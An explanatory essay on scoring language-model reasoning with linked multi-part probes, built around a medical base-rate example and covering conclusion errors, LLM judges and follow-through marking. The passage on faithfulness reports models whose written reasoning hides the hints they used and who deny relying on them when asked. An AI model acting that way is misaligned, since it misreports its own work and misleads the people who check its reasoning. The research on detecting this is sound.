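# Scoring language-model reasoning by the pattern of answers across linked questions

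## What linked questions reveal that a single answer does not

Researchers usually test a language model by asking it many separate questions and counting the right answers. Some instead ask several linked questions about one case and score the answers together. The pattern of right and wrong answers can then show at which step the model went wrong, which a count of right final answers cannot.

Four questions about a medical test serve as an example. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have an illness. The test detects 90% of the ill and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy.

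- (a) How many ill people test positive?
- (b) How many healthy people test positive?
- (c) What is the chance that a person who tests positive is ill?
- (d) Is such a person more likely to be ill than not?

Nine of the 10 ill people and 99 of the 990 healthy people test positive, so the chance in (c) is 9/108, or about 8.3%, and the answer to (d) is no. The four questions form a probe, a set of linked questions about one case that the tester scores together. Each question is a part. Part (d) is the conclusion question, because its correct answer follows from the answers to the other parts. A model's response pattern is its list of right and wrong answers across the probe.

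People find (c) hard. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) discusses a similar problem, in which 1% of women have cancer and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 10% of women without cancer. Only about 7% of women who test positive once have cancer, yet physicians often report the detection rate instead. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, because the reasoner forgets how rare the illness is. Such problems are easier with counts of people than with percentages, but they are still hard. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) cites an experiment in which 56% of participants solved a similar problem stated in counts. Parts (a) and (b) of the probe use counts for this reason.

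### Four response patterns

Suppose that a model gets (a) and (b) right. Its answers to (c) and (d) can still combine in several ways.

| Pattern | Answer to (c) | Answer to (d) | Score on (d) alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts correct | 8.3% | no | right |
| Conclusion error | 8.3% | yes | wrong |
| Wrong chance, conclusion follows from it | 90% | yes | wrong |
| Wrong chance, correct conclusion anyway | 90% | no | right |

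A conclusion error is a wrong conclusion given after correct answers to the questions it depends on. For example, a model may correctly calculate that about one in twelve people who test positive is ill, but then answer that a person who tests positive is probably ill. One such error proves little, because it may be a slip, a wrong answer to a question the model can usually answer.

A model that answers 90% and yes has made its mistake before the conclusion. It gave the detection rate as the chance of illness, and its conclusion follows from that wrong figure. The answers 90% and no contradict each other, although the conclusion is correct. A model could produce them by following the pattern of similar puzzles, in which the person usually turns out to be healthy, or by guessing, since a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being correct.

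A tester who scores only (d) sees two right answers and two wrong ones. The sound model gets the same mark as the one that contradicts itself, and the model that cannot compute the chance gets the same mark as the one that computes it and then ignores it. But the errors need different repairs. A model that answers 90% needs help with the calculation, perhaps a reminder to count the healthy people among the positives, even when its (d) happens to be right. That reminder would not help a model that already has 8.3% but fails to compare it with one half. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) hypothesize more generally that a remedy should work best when it targets the kind of error that has occurred. Their example is drawing many answers from a model and combining them, which can even out random variation but does not correct an error that all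 the answers share.

Part (d) is also a coarse check on (c). A model that divides 9 by 99 instead of by 108 gets 9.1% for (c), which is wrong, and then answers no, which is right and agrees with its own figure. Its ticks and crosses are the same as those of the model that answered 90% and no, but its answers are consistent with each other. The tester has to look at the value each model gave for (c) to tell the two models apart.

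Researchers summarize response patterns with several scores. If a model produces each of the four patterns in the table once, its part accuracy on (d), the share of correct answers to that part alone, is two in four. Its joint score, the share of probes with every part correct, is one in four. Its conditional conclusion accuracy, the share of correct conclusions among probes whose other parts are all correct, is one in two. A gate is a requirement that a probe must meet before its conclusion counts. The model's follow-through score, the share of conclusions that follow from its own earlier answers, correct or not, is two in four. This equals its accuracy on (d), but is based on a different pair of probes.

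All of these patterns occur in real systems. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (2020), Tang, Ng and Tung took 1,000 questions that each need facts from two documents and split each one into two simpler questions. One of the original questions asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film with Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The film is *End of Days* and the year is 1999. In their illustration, the system gets the year right but names the wrong film. They tabulated all eight combinations of right and wrong answers for three systems that predate today's chatbots. Of the full questions a system answered correctly, between 49.8% and 60.4% had at least one wrong sub-answer. The reverse case, with both sub-answers right and the full answer wrong, made up 3.0% to 4.9% of all questions.

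Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, counted the same patterns for a more recent model, Google's Gemma-3-27B. Among its correct full answers, only the first sub-answer was wrong in 7% of cases with everything in English, and in 33% for Chinese questions about documents in other languages. Among its wrong full answers, both sub-answers were right in 14% of cases in English, and in at most 18% for any language. Because the first percentages are shares of correct answers and the second are shares of wrong answers, a reader would need the underlying counts to add them up or tell which fault is more common.

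Meng and colleagues also tried to help the model on cases where it had answered both sub-questions correctly but the full question incorrectly. They asked it the sub-questions one at a time, then showed it its own answers before asking the full question. Its average score on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer rose from 7.16% to 39.77%. Some improvement was likely because the researchers had selected cases the model had failed. But telling the model to think step by step helped much less, which suggests that the explicit sub-questions contributed to the improvement. The method relies on sub-questions prepared in advance, and Meng and colleagues offer it only as a diagnostic tool.

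### Prompts, written reasoning and answer keys

The prompt is the text that a tester gives to a model. It contains the case and the questions, and often specifies a strict format for the reply so that a program can extract the numbers. Small changes to the prompt, such as reordering the questions, can change the answers.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Vitali and Banaji (2026) recount in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* that this began as a way of prompting, and that developers later trained models to produce longer and better reasoning of this kind. A tester cannot reliably skip the separate questions and read (a), (b) and (c) from the chain of thought, because the text may not faithfully record how the model reached its answer. Cai and colleagues warn that a chain of thought can be fluent and self-consistent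 while having no causal connection to the final answer.

Answers to separate questions are similarly limited, because they are evidence about what a model can answer, and any claim about its hidden computation needs further support. When Gemma-3-27B failed the first sub-question but got the full question right, it was still using information from the first document that it could not report when asked for it directly. Meng and colleagues showed this by deleting parts of the input and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The first document accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect.

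The answer key lists the answers that count as correct. For the medical probe, the key comes from arithmetic, though a tester should also accept 1/12 for 8.3%. Answers in words are harder to score. Tang and colleagues first required an exact match, which rejected "1986 to 2013" because the key had "from 1986 to 2013". Under a looser rule, the share of probes on which one of their systems got all three answers right rose from 23.0% to 36.3%, though the system itself had not changed. The more parts a probe has, the more likely it is that a strict key will reject a correct answer, and each such rejection looks like a fault in the model's reasoning.

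### Four kinds of link

The parts of a probe can depend on each other in different ways.

- One answer feeds the next: who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, and what government post did she hold?
- A recognised fact must be applied: does this guest have a nut allergy, and may she eat the almond cake?
- Answers must satisfy an identity: what is the chance of rain tomorrow, and what is the chance of no rain? (The two must sum to one.)
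- One fact comes up in several forms: is the shop open on Mondays, and does the shop close on Mondays?

Most links in the medical probe are of the feeding kind, since (a) and (b) feed (c), and (c) feeds (d). Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, draw such probes as graphs, with an arrow wherever one question needs the answer to another. An error in one answer can spread along the arrows to every answer that depends on it. Knowing how the questions connect is a separate ability from answering them. Given the sub-questions and the source paragraphs, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.981 out of 1 for drawing the right arrows but only 0.468 for its answers to the sub-questions. Meta's older Llama-3.1-70B scored lower on the arrows (0.909) and higher on the answers (0.625). The answer scores measure word overlap with a key, so part of GPT-5's shortfall may come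 from its phrasing.

Applying a fact may require no calculation. The guest's allergy is explicit in the case, and a model can repeat it when asked but still approve the cake. *ChatGPT and post-test probability (2023)* describes a related difficulty in medical diagnosis, where the reasoner must translate medical terms into probabilities, calculate, and translate the result back. An early version of ChatGPT could partly imitate this procedure but did not carry it out reliably. In the medical probe, (d) tests whether the model can translate the result back into medical terms.

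A researcher can use a mathematical identity to check a model's answers against each other. Vitali and Banaji told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model estimated how likely each person was to be the doctor, then estimated again after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. It also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. The second estimate should follow from the model's other answers by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

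Both models came close to the rule, but the order of the questions mattered. In nearly every session, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero, which implies that the person who operated is certainly the doctor. Claude's estimates of the probability that it was the doctor were all 100% (210 of 210) when it gave those shares first, but had a median of 95% when it gave them last, which does not quite fit the zero it then gave.

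A model's answers are coherent if they agree with one another, whether or not they are true. Checking coherence requires no answer key, but coherence guarantees little about correctness. In the medical probe, the model that answers 90% and yes is coherent, but both answers are wrong.

Asking for one fact in several forms also tests coherence, provided that the forms are equivalent. Meng and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B the same questions in five languages and translated the documents to match. Its word-overlap score was 56 in English and 32 in Chinese. Some of that gap may come from the machine translation or from how the score treats Chinese text, so the 24-point difference may not be due entirely to the model contradicting itself.

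### Diagnosing faulty subtraction

Education researchers used patterns of wrong answers for diagnosis decades before language models existed. The best-known work is John Seely Brown and Richard Burton's 1978 article on a computer system called BUGGY. They borrowed the programmer's word "bug" for a pupil's faulty rule. VanLehn's *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* summarizes the finding that pupils had a surprisingly large variety of bugs, small misconceptions that cause systematic errors.

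One common bug in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A pupil with this bug computes 15300 − 9522 as 14222 instead of 5778. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, explain how a computer can find such bugs. They split subtraction into small procedures, such as borrowing from the next column, and wrote faulty versions of each. The program swaps in one or more faulty versions, works the same problems as the pupil, and compares the answers.

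The 1977 report also describes a boy whose teacher misjudged him after seeing only his final answer. When a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit that he should have carried and dropped the other one. In a word problem about a family's road trip, he correctly worked out that he had to add 2975 and 1828, but he got 3191 instead of 4803. His teacher saw only the 3191 and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well as arithmetic. Had the teacher first asked him which numbers to add, his answer would have shown that he understood the word problem.

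Several bugs can produce the same wrong answer, so the choice of questions matters too. In a training game built on BUGGY, a team of teachers saw an imaginary pupil give 13 for 17 + 5. They guessed that the pupil added the carried digit to the digit beside it. Under that rule, 7 + 5 is 12, 1 + 2 is 3, and the 3 is written after the 1 from 17. The guess matched the pupil's answers to the team's own test problems, which were much like the first. Then the game gave them 21 + 39. The team's rule gives 51, but the pupil's answer was 15. Adding up all the digits in each problem gives both 13 and 15.

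Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, say that a pupil has a bug only if a faulty rule generates the pupil's answers for an entire test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. They distinguish bugs from slips, where the pupil does something unintended. Probes for language models usually try to establish only which step failed, not the rule behind the failure. Researchers had catalogued the faulty rules for subtraction in detail, but Orey and J. Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, reported that programs that used this method had been unable to diagnose about half of the children they analysed.

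## Where the model's intermediate answer comes from

A model can draw a wrong conclusion from its own answer only if it has that answer available. A language model works from the text in its input and whatever it has already written in its reply. Suppose a tester asks part (c) of the medical probe in one conversation and part (d) in a new one, and the model answers 8.3% and then yes. The answers contradict each other, but the model did not infer the yes from the 8.3%, because that figure was not in the second conversation. It may have worked out the chance again and got 90%, or it may not have worked it out at all.

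A tester can obtain the intermediate answer, here the answer to (c), in five ways. In the table, a mismatch means (c) is right and (d) is wrong.

| Arrangement | What the model has when it answers (d) | What a mismatch shows | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts in one prompt | The case, all the questions and any answers it has already written | A wrong conclusion from a visible answer, if the model wrote (c) before (d) | The questions may interfere with each other |
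| Parts asked in turn in one conversation | The case, the earlier questions and its own answers to them | A wrong conclusion from its own visible answer | The earlier questions act as hints |
| Parts asked in separate prompts | The case and (d) | Two inconsistent replies | The model may work out (c) differently each time |
| Correct answer supplied by the tester | The case, (d) and the correct answer to (c) | Failure to use a fact in the prompt | The model may trust the tester's answer more than its own, and the answer key may be wrong |
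| Answer read from the written reasoning | Everything in its reasoning | Disagreement between the reasoning and the final answer | The reasoning may not have produced the answer, and whoever reads it may misjudge it |

When all parts are in one prompt, the answer to (c) can inform (d) only if it comes first, because the model writes its reply from beginning to end. If the tester asks for the conclusion at the top, the model may pick a probability that fits the conclusion it has already given. Models that reason before they reply may settle all four answers in their reasoning and only copy them into the reply, so the order of the reply may not be the order in which they reached the answers.

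When the tester asks the parts in turn, (d) is not yet in the model's context when it answers (c), so it cannot adjust its figure to suit the conclusion. But parts (a) and (b) lead it to count the healthy people who test positive, which it might not do if (d) were the only question. A correct answer to (d) therefore does not show that the model would answer (d) correctly without the earlier questions.

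### Asking several questions at once

Putting several questions in one prompt can lower a model's scores, though the size of the effect depends on the questions. In *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2025) used existing tests to build ZeMPE, a benchmark of 53,100 prompts that each contain several problems. They tested 13 models from five families and found that the models could generally handle several problems from one source at once, but did worse under some conditions.

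In *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, an earlier version of the work, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024) report results for seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, on tasks such as labelling a sentence as positive or negative. The models were right 75.5% of the time with one item per prompt and 72.3% with 3 to 100 items. Their mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the list.

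The items in those lists were unrelated, whereas the parts of a probe are linked. *Compound-QA* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested linked questions, such as why online learning has spread so quickly and, based on those reasons, how it has affected society and individuals. GPT-4o wrote 1,500 such questions with reference answers, and people checked them. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each tested model's answer was at least as good as the reference. Its verdicts agreed with human ones 84% of the time.

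Hou and colleagues found that two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and InternLM2.5-7B, did substantially worse when given all the sub-questions in one prompt than when given one per turn of a conversation. The models also wrote much shorter answers to the combined questions, which may explain part of the drop. That effect would be smaller in a probe that asks only for numbers or a yes or no.

The position of a question also affected scores. Hou and colleagues moved three largely independent sub-questions around within a prompt. Scores were lowest in the middle position in four of the six comparisons, and one sub-question scored 51.3 when it came first and 44.5 when it came in the middle. Wang and colleagues had found no clear effect of position in their lists, so a tester cannot know in advance whether position will affect a new probe.

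The open models that Hou and colleagues tested sometimes skipped a sub-question or blended two into one answer. In a probe, either fault would make the model seem unable to answer a sub-question that it could answer if asked separately. These results may overstate the problem for stronger models. The best of the nine models, Qwen3-32B, did far better on the combined questions than the other eight, but Hou and colleagues did not report how well it answered the same questions one at a time.

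### Asking in separate prompts

Separate prompts stop the questions from interfering with each other, but they also let the answers become inconsistent. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the seven models a numbered list of texts and asked which numbers belonged under each label. In one version, they requested the lists for all the labels in a single prompt. In the other, they used one prompt per label, so the model listed the positive sentences in one reply and the negative sentences in another.

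Accuracy was 19.9 percentage points lower with one prompt per label, and the models more often put the same text under two labels or under none. When a model writes all the lists in one reply, the first list is in its context while it writes the second, so such contradictions are easier to avoid. Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that models lack internal planning. A simpler reading is that the model has to classify every text again in each prompt, and nothing makes the classifications agree. On either reading, the model has not drawn a wrong conclusion from an answer in its context.

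The same limit applies to the counts by Tang and colleagues and by Meng and colleagues. Both teams asked the sub-questions and the full question separately, so two correct sub-answers followed by a wrong full answer show an inconsistency between replies. The follow-up by Meng and colleagues does not have this limit, because they gave Gemma-3-27B its own correct sub-answers before the full question. The questions the model still got wrong are better candidates for conclusion errors.

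### Supplying the correct answer

A tester who writes the correct 8.3% into the prompt tests only the step from (c) to (d). Every probe then counts, including those where the model would have got (c) wrong. Researchers using false-belief stories do something similar when they remind the model what a character believes.

Wang and colleagues used this method to find out why their models did so badly at listing texts by label. The models might have been bad at picking numbers from a list, or they might have struggled to classify the texts and pick out numbers at the same time. The researchers replaced each news item with its correct topic label and asked for the numbers again. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B now scored close to 100%, and the gap between one prompt and separate prompts almost disappeared. The models could pick out the numbers, so their difficulty was in doing both tasks together.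 But the change also made the task much easier, since the models only had to find matching words.

The method depends on a correct answer key. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They judged 16 of the reference answers to be incorrect or physically defective. If a tester inserted such an answer as an intermediate step, a model could reason correctly from it and still reach a wrong conclusion.

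Models may also give a supplied answer more weight than their own work. Yeadon and colleagues asked seven models to find the first mistake in written solutions to physics problems. In 177 cases, a model given only the problem and the solution located the mistake exactly. The researchers then added the solution's wrong final answer to the prompt and labelled it as known to be correct. In 98 of those cases, the model reported no mistake. When they supplied the true answer instead, this happened in only 2 cases.

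The task in that experiment was to check someone else's solution, so the result may not carry over exactly to probes. But it suggests that a model could use 8.3% correctly when the tester supplies it and still ignore the same figure when it has calculated it itself. A failure with the supplied figure is easier to interpret, because the model got (d) wrong even though the prompt stated the correct chance.

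### Reading the answer from written reasoning

The model has often already written down its intermediate answer, so the tester does not have to ask for it. For example, in games where a model repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs, researchers can search its reasoning for the value it calculated for each option.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRubric*, give a real example of a mismatch. The model VL-Rethinker had to measure a line against a ruler in a picture. It wrote that the line was approximately 5 cm long, then gave 4 as its final answer. Jia and colleagues tested eleven models that can read images and discounted correct answers that the model's own reasoning did not support. This lowered the models' average accuracy by 1.2 to 5.6 percentage points.

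Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, defines six other ways that reasoning and answer can fail to fit together, and uses a second model as a judge to look for them in transcripts of AI safety tests. The table gives a made-up example of each from the medical probe.

| Type | What the judge looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent reasoning | The text does not engage with the question | "The user is asking about a medical test." |
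| Contradictory reasoning | The reasoning argues for incompatible conclusions | "The chance is 8.3%, so illness is unlikely. The chance is 90%, so illness is likely." |
| Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent and reaches no conclusion | Figures from the case in no clear order |
| Reasoning reversal | The reasoning reaches one conclusion and the answer gives another | "The chance is 8.3%, so the person is probably healthy." Answer: yes |
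| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores a specific point in the reasoning | The reasoning notes the 99 healthy people who test positive, but the answer counts only the ill |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer | "I need to find the chance of illness." Answer: 8.33% |

The judge goes through the types in this order and assigns the first one that fits. A model may consider several possibilities before it settles on one, and a one-letter answer is acceptable if it follows from the reasoning. The judge does not check whether the reasoning is right. Reasoning reversal is the closest of the six types to a conclusion error, but it is a conclusion error only if the reasoning reached the correct result.

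Santano applied the judge to Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. On moral questions about unfamiliar beings, the judge flagged about 1% of the replies from Gemini and DeepSeek and 10% of those from gpt-oss. Rates were mostly higher on multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation. The highest was 26%, for Gemini on questions about which stage of the model's development a given text came from.

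Few of these cases look like conclusion errors. In most, the reasoning was absent or perfunctory, and some of these gaps may reflect what the developers make available. Google provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the full text may have contained steps the summary left out. One of DeepSeek's flagged replies had an empty reasoning field. Santano had also planned to test GPT-5.4, but it returned no reasoning under the settings used.

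In one flagged reversal, Gemini had to say where some text from a software build file came from. According to the summary of its reasoning, it first favoured pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It then argued that the question's wording pointed to an evaluation, but it answered pretraining. The summary might have left out a further change of mind, in which case the answer would match the full reasoning.

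Another flag is debatable. An instance of gpt-oss decided not to recommend faster drilling that might kill organisms near the drill site. In its reasoning, it mentioned that it could add a neutral statement about the ethics, but it settled on a brief refusal and then gave one. The judge flagged the answer as reasoning abandonment because the neutral statement was missing.

### Asking again after the reasoning

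A tester can also use the model to find which answer its reasoning supports. In *TrAC*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) keep the model's finished reasoning, add the words "The final answer is" and have the model complete the sentence without any new reasoning. If this answer differs from the model's original answer, the reasoning may not support the original.

They illustrate this with an invented reply to the equation 3(x − 2) = 24. The model correctly works out that x = 10 by dividing both sides by 3 to get x − 2 = 8 and then adding 2. But it gives 8, the number from the earlier step, as its final answer. When the tester asks again after the same reasoning, the model answers 10.

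Yu and colleagues tested six open models, including Qwen3-8B, on five sets of mathematics problems. The two answers agreed for 87.6% of the replies that were originally correct, but for only 24.7% of those that were wrong. So the models usually did not repeat a wrong answer when asked again after the same reasoning. Random variation in word choice cannot fully explain this, because Qwen3-8B's two answers to one set of problems agreed in only 77.1% of cases even when it always chose the most likely next word.

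But a disagreement does not mean the reasoning was right. The second answer may be wrong too, or the model may have needed more than the 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) that Yu and colleagues allowed. In about one in eight of the originally correct replies, the second answer differed from the correct first answer. To identify a case like 10 and 8, the tester still has to check both answers against the answer key.

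### Correct answers after faulty reasoning

The opposite pattern, a correct answer after faulty reasoning, can look like a lucky guess. Yeadon and colleagues examined how often it is one. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning.

In 8 of the 24, the model made the error while exploring an approach, or repaired it before the end. In 7, the error was in an extra claim that the question did not require. Another 7 contained an arithmetic or algebra mistake too small to change the answer. Only 2 had a substantive failure in the argument for the answer.

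One of those two questions asked whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but argued that this was because the amplitude of the resonance decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values in a physical model lie below 14. The language model wrongly assumed that two of the values were equal, but its count was still correct because both values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14.

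The numbers depend on difficult judgements. Physicists labelled most of the solutions, and AI models separately labelled all of them by debating each other. The two sets of labels agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79.3% of cases. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions. Even if a few labels changed, most of the errors would still be ones the answer did not depend on.

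In a well-built probe, the tester chooses the parts so that the conclusion depends on them. In written reasoning, the model also includes side remarks and abandoned attempts, and a mistake in one of those is not evidence of how it reached its conclusion. A tester who scores every false sentence as a wrong intermediate answer would therefore count too many correct conclusions as lucky guesses.

### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

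All of these methods face the objection that the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the process behind the answer. Santano reviews several experiments that found models' reasoning is often not faithful. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that features of the prompt swayed models' explanations without being mentioned in them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues planted hints in questions. When models used a hint, their reasoning revealed this less than 20% of the time. Walden and Wanner reported in 2026 that models deny having relied on a hint even when asked directly.

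If the reasoning is unfaithful, the model that writes 8.3% and answers yes may never have used the 8.3%. It could have reached the yes from something else, such as the test's high detection rate. The text and the answer would still conflict, but not because the model made a faulty inference. Agreement between them doesn't show that the model used the written reasoning either, since a model can write a sound argument for an answer it reached in another way.

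Despite this objection, the reasoning text does affect what a model says when asked again. Yu and colleagues measured how well a model's second answers, together with the probability it gave them, separated correct replies from wrong ones. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct reply ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was 0.834 when the model was given its own finished reasoning, 0.734 when it was given only the question, and 0.681 when the reasoning was shuffled. This comparison does not settle whether the reasoning determined the first answer.

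How closely the two are connected also depends on training. Jia and colleagues started with a model whose average accuracy fell by 3.8 points when they excluded correct answers that its reasoning did not support. After training that rewarded only correct final answers, excluding such answers lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. When training also rewarded the model for going through the key steps of a solution, the figure was 2.0 points. Models both scored those steps and judged the mismatches, so the training may partly have taught the model to write what such judges accept. Still, the larger drop after training on final answers alone gives a reason to expect mismatches in models trained mainly that way.

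To show that an answer came from the reasoning, a tester has to change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. In the medical probe, the tester could replace 8.3% with 83% in the model's text and let the model continue from there. If (d) changes from no to yes, the model is using the figure. If (d) stays the same, a mismatch between that figure and the conclusion is weak evidence about the model's ability to draw conclusions. Without this test, the tester can report only that the text and the answer disagree.

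### How well automated judges detect a mismatch

When there are thousands of replies, researchers usually use another model to judge what the reasoning supports. They report the judge's precision, which is the share of its flags that are genuine mismatches, and its recall, which is the share of genuine mismatches that it flags.

Santano tested three judges on 60 transcripts, most of which contained a deliberately inserted fault. Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.71, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.73 and 0.63, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 0.92 and 0.39. Even Opus missed all five examples of contradictory reasoning, though its recall was 0.75 on reasoning reversal, the type of fault that matters most for conclusion errors. Jia and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's verdicts by hand and report a precision above 0.90 and a recall above 0.85.

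Those precision figures may be too high for ordinary replies, because mismatches are often rare there, while more than half of Santano's test transcripts were inconsistent. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 replies contain a mismatch. A judge with a recall of 0.71 finds about 14 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 980 sound replies, it raises about 20 false alarms, so most of its flags are wrong. Opus passed all 15 sound transcripts in the test, but 15 are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2%.

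Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) report similarly low mismatch rates in *Beg to Differ*. They gave six models multiple-choice questions, mostly about history and politics, in six languages. For each reply, they removed the final answer and had Llama-4-Scout choose the option that the reasoning supported. Depending on the model, Llama-4-Scout's choice differed from the original answer in 0.9% to 3.1% of replies in English and 8.5% to 13.3% in Korean.

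Removing the final answer is a sensible precaution because it keeps the judge from reading the reasoning to fit that answer. But on 24 replies where two people had agreed on an option, the judge chose the same option only 62.5% of the time. The two people had agreed with each other 80% of the time. With a judge this unreliable, the exact rates mean little. The difference between English and Korean is large enough to be worth investigating, but part of it may come from translating the Korean replies into English before the judge read them.

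A conclusion error also requires the reasoning to be correct up to the conclusion, which is harder for models to judge. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check the physics solutions without a reference answer. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on faulty and sound solutions, was 0.637, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 0.844. On average, the models identified the exact step of the first mistake in only 26% of the faulty solutions.

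The tester can avoid much of this judging if the answer key also covers the intermediate answers. In the medical probe, the model can write its answer to (c) in a fixed place before it answers (d), and a program can compare both with the key, so no judge has to read the reasoning. But the tester then has to ask for (c) explicitly, which may change the answer to (d).

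## Scoring a pattern of answers

A tester who has a model's answers and a key can score them by several rules, and the rules can rank the same models differently. If every probe has the same number of parts, the four main scores are simple fractions:

- Mean part accuracy = correct parts ÷ all parts
- Joint score = probes with every part correct ÷ all probes
- Conditional conclusion accuracy = probes with every part correct ÷ probes with every part before the conclusion correct
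- Follow-through score = probes whose conclusion follows from the model's own earlier answers ÷ all probes

Mean part accuracy gives credit for each correct answer, while the joint score gives none for three correct parts out of four. Conditional conclusion accuracy measures how often the last step is correct when the earlier ones are correct. Researchers who study multi-step questions often report the share of wrong last steps in these cases instead, and call it the compositionality gap. The follow-through score gives credit for a last step that is consistent with the earlier answers, even if they contain a mistake.

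The next table applies the four rules to the medical probe. The model answers (a) and (b) correctly in every row.

| Answers to (c) and (d) | Parts correct | Joint | Conditional | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3%, no | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8.3%, yes | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90%, yes | 2 of 4 | 0 | left out | 1 |
| 90%, no | 3 of 4 | 0 | left out | 0 |
| Score over all four probes | 12/16 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% | 1/2 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |

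Counting correct parts gives the lowest score to the model that answers 90% and yes, although it made only one mistake. It got the probability wrong and drew its conclusion from that, so both parts are wrong. The model that answers 90% and no scores higher because its second answer is correct, even though it contradicts the first.

When probes differ in length, a tester also has to choose how to average their scores. Suppose a model gets 2 of 2 parts right on one probe and 5 of 10 on another. Pooling the parts gives 7 out of 12, or 58%. Averaging the two probes' scores, 100% and 50%, gives 75%.

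### Credit after an earlier mistake

School examiners use follow-through credit too. AQA's *Notes and guidance* (2024), an English exam board's advice to teachers, defines follow-through marks as marks for correct working after a mistake in an earlier step. In one example, pupils must work out a grid of four numbers and multiply it by another grid. A pupil who gets the first grid wrong but multiplies it correctly loses one mark out of three. Another pupil gets both the first grid and one number in the product wrong, and does not receive the follow-through mark. If a question has separate parts (a) and (b), a pupil who loses marks in (a) can still get full marks in (b).

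A tester can apply the same rule to any part of a probe that depends on earlier parts. Suppose a model answers 90 to part (a), perhaps because it confuses the detection rate with the number of people, and 99 to part (b). The chance that follows from these figures is 90/189, or 47.6%. If the model gives that answer to (c) and then answers no to (d), it has made one mistake and reasoned correctly from it. If it instead answers 9, 99 and 90%, the mistake is in the step to (c), because 90% does not follow from 9 and 99.

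Some mistakes make the next step easier. If a model answers 0 to part (b), its answer implies that everyone who tests positive is ill, so the chance in (c) is 100% and the model barely has to calculate. AQA allows for this when a pupil miscopies a number. In a worked example, the examiner gives method marks after checking that the wrong number has not made the question easier.

For part (d), a program can assign follow-through credit by comparing the model's own figure for (c) with 50%. In longer written work, a marker has to judge which steps follow from earlier ones, and language models can be too generous. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) describes a solution with a wrong substitution. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated it as a minor numerical error and gave 4 marks out of 5. The human marker gave 1, because the substitution invalidated the field strength and the acceleration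 that the student calculated from it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a Gemini model identified a student's incorrect simplification of a function but still gave partial credit for later work on the wrong function. The expert gave that solution 2 marks out of 14. These two cases show that the problem occurs, but not how often.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, uses a stricter rule. If a model wrongly claims to hear a dog bark and then uses the bark to choose an answer, both steps count as incorrect, and the second is assigned the same error type as the first. A later step that only restates the reasoning so far can still count as correct. The rule helps a tester find every statement that depends on an error, but it is a poor measure of whether the model can draw conclusions, because it marks a valid inference from a false claim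 as wrong.

*Mr.LHDR* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise between mean part accuracy and the joint score. Its benchmark has 102 research questions, each with about 12 intermediate conclusions that a system must reach on the way to a short final answer. Under its dependency-aware score, a conclusion earns credit only if it and everything it depends on are correct. In the medical probe, this rule would lower the score for the answers "90%" and "no" from 3 of 4 to 2 of 4, because (d) depends on (c), which is wrong. The other three rows would keep their marks, and the average would fall from 75% to 69%.

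Guo and colleagues publish all of these scores side by side. In the table, "strict" means that the final answer and every intermediate conclusion are correct.

| Model | Final answer | Strict | Mean over conclusions | Dependency-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.1% | 34.3% | 73.6% | 70.3% |
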